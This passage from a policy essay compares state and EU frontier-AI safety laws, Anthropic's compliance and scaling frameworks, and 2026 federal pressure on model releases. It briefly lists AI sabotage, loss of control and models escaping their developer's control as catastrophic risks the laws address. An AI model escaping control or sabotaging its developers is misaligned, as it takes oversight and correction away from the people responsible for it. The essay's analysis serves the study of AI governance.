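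The companies have a partial defense, because Sacks's challenge asked them to do separately what they had said would work only together. Any company that slowed alone would fall behind, but slowing by agreement would risk treble damages, a danger that the September lawsuit made concrete. The administration was also asking them to police themselves and meet regularly on standards while opposing the exemption that would have let them agree on the hardest question.

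Amodei's November proposals are some evidence against the capture theory, at least for Anthropic. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with it. A company looking for protection from competition and lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him on both points, despite doubting his wider strategy. Costly audits could still burden small developers more than Anthropic, whatever Amodei intends.

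Sacks's test was partly fair, however. Antitrust law allows a company to announce its own speed limit, publish how much computing power it devotes to its next model, or admit evaluators as Anthropic did. Each step would give rivals something definite to match without an agreement. The companies asked for permission to act together before most of them had tried the steps they could lawfully take alone.

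## How voluntary practices became legal duties

While AI companies debated what antitrust law would let them agree on, legislatures were making some of the companies' existing practices compulsory. California's SB 53, the first American law of this kind, took its main duty from the practice of publishing safety frameworks. In the law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature found that major developers had already made this "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York's lawmakers put almost the same finding into their own law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate).

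### What the laws took over

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws share a core template. They cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded that computing threshold, but that analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027. The laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models.

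All three laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must still comply with the Act.

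| Law | Duties start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

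The European dates come from the timeline in TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude's behaviour*. The next table shows what each law requires of the largest developers.

| Practice | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Red-teaming | Explain how the company uses outside testers | Same | Same | Test models adversarially |
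| System card | Publish a report by the day of release | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Report to the regulator |
| Capability thresholds | Publish a framework and follow it | Same | Same, from 2028 | Write a framework and follow it |
| Outside audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 | Not required yearly, but signers assign responsibility for assurance |
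| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Required for serious incidents |

The state laws strengthened system cards more than any other voluntary practice. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model, and a system card counts as the report if it contains the required information. The White House and Seoul pledges had set no deadline. Under SB 53, a model is deployed once the company makes it available for outsiders to use. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough for the law to cover, Google could not have excused its late system card by calling the model experimental. The rule is weaker for updates, because a company must report on a "substantially modified" model but describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

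The state laws do much less for red-teaming. A large developer must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and report how much outsiders took part, but it could apparently comply by reporting that none did. The laws set no minimum number of testers or weeks of testing. OpenAI cut testing time when competition increased, and a company could do the same today without breaking any of these laws, unless its own framework promised more time.

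No law requires staged release, but SB 53 affects how companies do it. The law counts giving a model to a small group of customers as deployment, unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company that starts with a restricted release therefore has to publish its report at that point, rather than when the public gets access.

The promise to pause is also missing from the state laws. A framework must describe how the developer considers its test results and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it need not name any result that would stop development. The European code goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute, its signers agree to decide whether to develop, release and use a model based on whether they consider its risks acceptable. Anthropic announced that it intended to sign.

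### Whether lawmakers require only what companies already do

In February 2026, Karnofsky argued that in the current political climate, laws requiring what AI companies already do are much easier to pass than laws requiring something none of them does. The history of the state laws mostly supports him.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by the state senator who later wrote SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Newsom then convened a working group to design a new approach. Lawmakers narrowed the requirements before passing a law. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reports that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting down some AI systems. A bill summary in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026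 Regular Session* describes yearly independent audits as part of SB 53. The law Newsom signed omits these audits, which companies were not commissioning, and requires the frameworks and cards they were already publishing.

New York similarly cut the maximum fines in the final version of its RAISE Act by 90%. The original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

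But some of the duties that survived were new. Companies had not generally promised to report dangerous incidents to a state agency within days. New York also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file identifying its main owners, and it charges these developers for the cost of the program. Neither duty began as an industry practice, but both are fairly easy to meet, so they are only weak evidence against Karnofsky's view.

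California's rule on internal use is a better counterexample. By default, a large developer must send the state a summary every three months of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. When the law passed in September 2025, no frontier company regularly published anything comparable. Anthropic promised its Risk Reports five months later, and Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents look broadly consistent with what California requires. The legal duty came before the voluntary practice here, but may not have caused it, since Karnofsky had been pushing for Anthropic's new policy since February 2025.

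The Illinois audit is the most demanding new duty. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the results. The auditor sees unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the duty begins.

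Even the Illinois audit requirement had a partial forerunner in Anthropic's scaling policy, which already provided for a third party to check each year whether the company had kept its main procedural commitments. But Anthropic could drop that check by rewriting its policy, and no other company seems to have had a regular audit as extensive as the Illinois one. The law made a much stricter version of Anthropic's limited practice mandatory for all large developers.

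Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the Illinois law. This suggests a small correction to Karnofsky's claim. A law may be easier to pass when leading companies don't fight it, whether or not they already do what it requires. Companies that already meet a requirement usually don't fight it, because they give up little by accepting it and may gain if their rivals have to meet it too. For example, Anthropic had proposed in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* to require system cards at release and make it illegal to lie about following a framework, and both ideas are in SB 53.

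Karnofsky's claim is strongest for the most burdensome safeguards. He observed that lawmakers had not come close to making a company pause, and none of the three states has required a pause.

### Following rules a company wrote itself

SB 53 requires each company to publish a framework explaining how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights, but it doesn't require the approach to be a good one. It also makes the company's promises enforceable, so the company's legal duties depend on what it chooses to write. If a company writes that two outside firms will test every new model for three weeks, that promise is enforceable, but a rival that writes that it "may consult outside experts where appropriate" can release a model without outside testing and still comply.

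New York requires slightly more, because companies there must describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. According to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the state also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. That office could eventually set actual standards for some of these subjects.

For now, the laws mostly enforce safety frameworks like the twelve that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated, with a median score of 18%. The European code is closer to a standard because signers must base the decision to go ahead on whether the risk is acceptable. But each signer still judges that itself, at least until the regulator challenges its judgment.

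Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who made a reasonable case for leaving so much to companies. Ball argued that prescribing so little may be a strength of SB 53, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to identify the best standards. A detailed rule written in 2023 might have required tests that later models easily passed or that measured the wrong thing. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't think it follows that companies should write their own. One alternative is the system used in American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards under a government regulator's supervision.

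California's fines are too small to change much by themselves. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can pay up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, and only the attorney general can sue to recover it. Gallagher reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in less than half an hour, so in the two-company example the fine would rarely exceed the gain from launching early. The European maximum for a company of that size would be $600 million, which could affect a launch decision.

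A lawsuit would also embarrass a company and could force it to disclose internal documents, so the full penalty in California is larger than the fine. But this gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks that are hard to break. A company that exceeds its own published limit now risks a lawsuit as well as the bad press it risked before SB 53, and it can avoid both by not publishing an exact limit.

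The laws require a company's framework to cover all ten subjects, and they prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how the company follows its framework. The company must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. But the justification does not need official approval, so a company can lawfully weaken its framework if it does so openly.

### Anthropic's separate framework for the law

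Anthropic gave the clearest example of how a company might respond to SB 53. On December 19, 2025, it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It could have used its existing safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but instead published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

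Anthropic said the new framework would satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the scaling policy would remain voluntary and describe best practice even where that went beyond the law. The framework covers hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability and describes how Anthropic approaches safeguards, secures model weights and responds to incidents.

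The Midas Project objected that this document was much thinner than the scaling policy. As Gallagher describes the criticism, the document defined tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore remained in the scaling policy, which no court could enforce, while the enforceable document contained few commitments. Gallagher expected other companies to do the same if even the most safety-conscious one used the law to minimize its commitments.

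Anthropic does not seem to have replied to this criticism directly, but its original explanation addresses part of it. A company may want to aim higher than it can guarantee, and if every aim became a legal duty, it would probably stop publishing the ambitious ones. Having two documents let Anthropic keep its aims public. But with this explanation, Anthropic in effect concedes the critics' main point, that the law does not bind it to its best-known safety promises.

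The compliance framework is weaker in some respects, but it covers dangers that Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy no longer lists. In February 2026 Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from that policy, along with references to hacking. The compliance framework it had described in December covered all three, and so does California's definition of catastrophic risk. The law therefore gave Anthropic a reason to keep them in the compliance framework.

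Anthropic did not need the second framework in order to drop its general promise to pause, which it did two months later, though having a separate document made the change legally simpler. If the scaling policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, continuing after the promise required a pause could have led to a fine. But Anthropic could still have changed the policy first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. It published a long justification anyway.

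In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly" as models became more capable or competition grew. The word "quietly" was accurate, because the law still allows a company to abandon a commitment if it says so.

The wider evidence that legal duties make companies publish less is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that several leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and Anthropic now publishes two documents instead of one. The evidence is stronger that the laws encourage a company to promise less in the document that binds it, though so far it comes mainly from Anthropic. The Illinois audits may do little to prevent this. Gallagher argued that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the company designed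 the document to be easy to satisfy.

### Federal pressure in June 2026

The Trump administration opposed state laws like these. It issued an executive order to limit them through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, as IAPP reported. In March 2026, it recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. Illinois passed its law anyway. By then, the federal government had begun to influence which models companies could release, through methods much less predictable than the state laws.

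In June, the president signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Crowell & Moring note that the order did not set the computing threshold above which the framework would cover a model, and left that to the director of the National Security Agency.

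On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

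This gave staged release and early government testing some federal backing, though the state laws require neither. Companies got little of the certainty that laws usually provide. A developer can work out from SB 53 when its report is due, but in June no public rule set out which abilities might lead the Commerce Department to pull a model from the market.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 looked like a staged release, but it is poor evidence of a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because OpenAI had a reason to comply with the government's request whatever other companies did or expected. If OpenAI already knew what had happened to Anthropic, it would have been sensible to treat a request from the same government as an order. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercive pressure.

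The norm may still exist alongside the government pressure. In the spring, Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted access to models with strong hacking skills, apparently without any such order, so the pressure may only have reinforced something they were already willing to do. A law can also reinforce a norm. Researchers were criticizing companies for missing system cards well before SB 53 added a deadline, and the law didn't make their criticism any less sincere.

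But federal pressure of this kind depends on what officials want at the time. The administration that asked OpenAI to limit a release also pressed companies to keep new models from British testers, then dropped that request a few weeks later. Companies might abandon a practice just as quickly if officials lost interest. Better evidence of a norm would be a company restricting a dangerous model more than the government had asked, or its rivals objecting when it did not.
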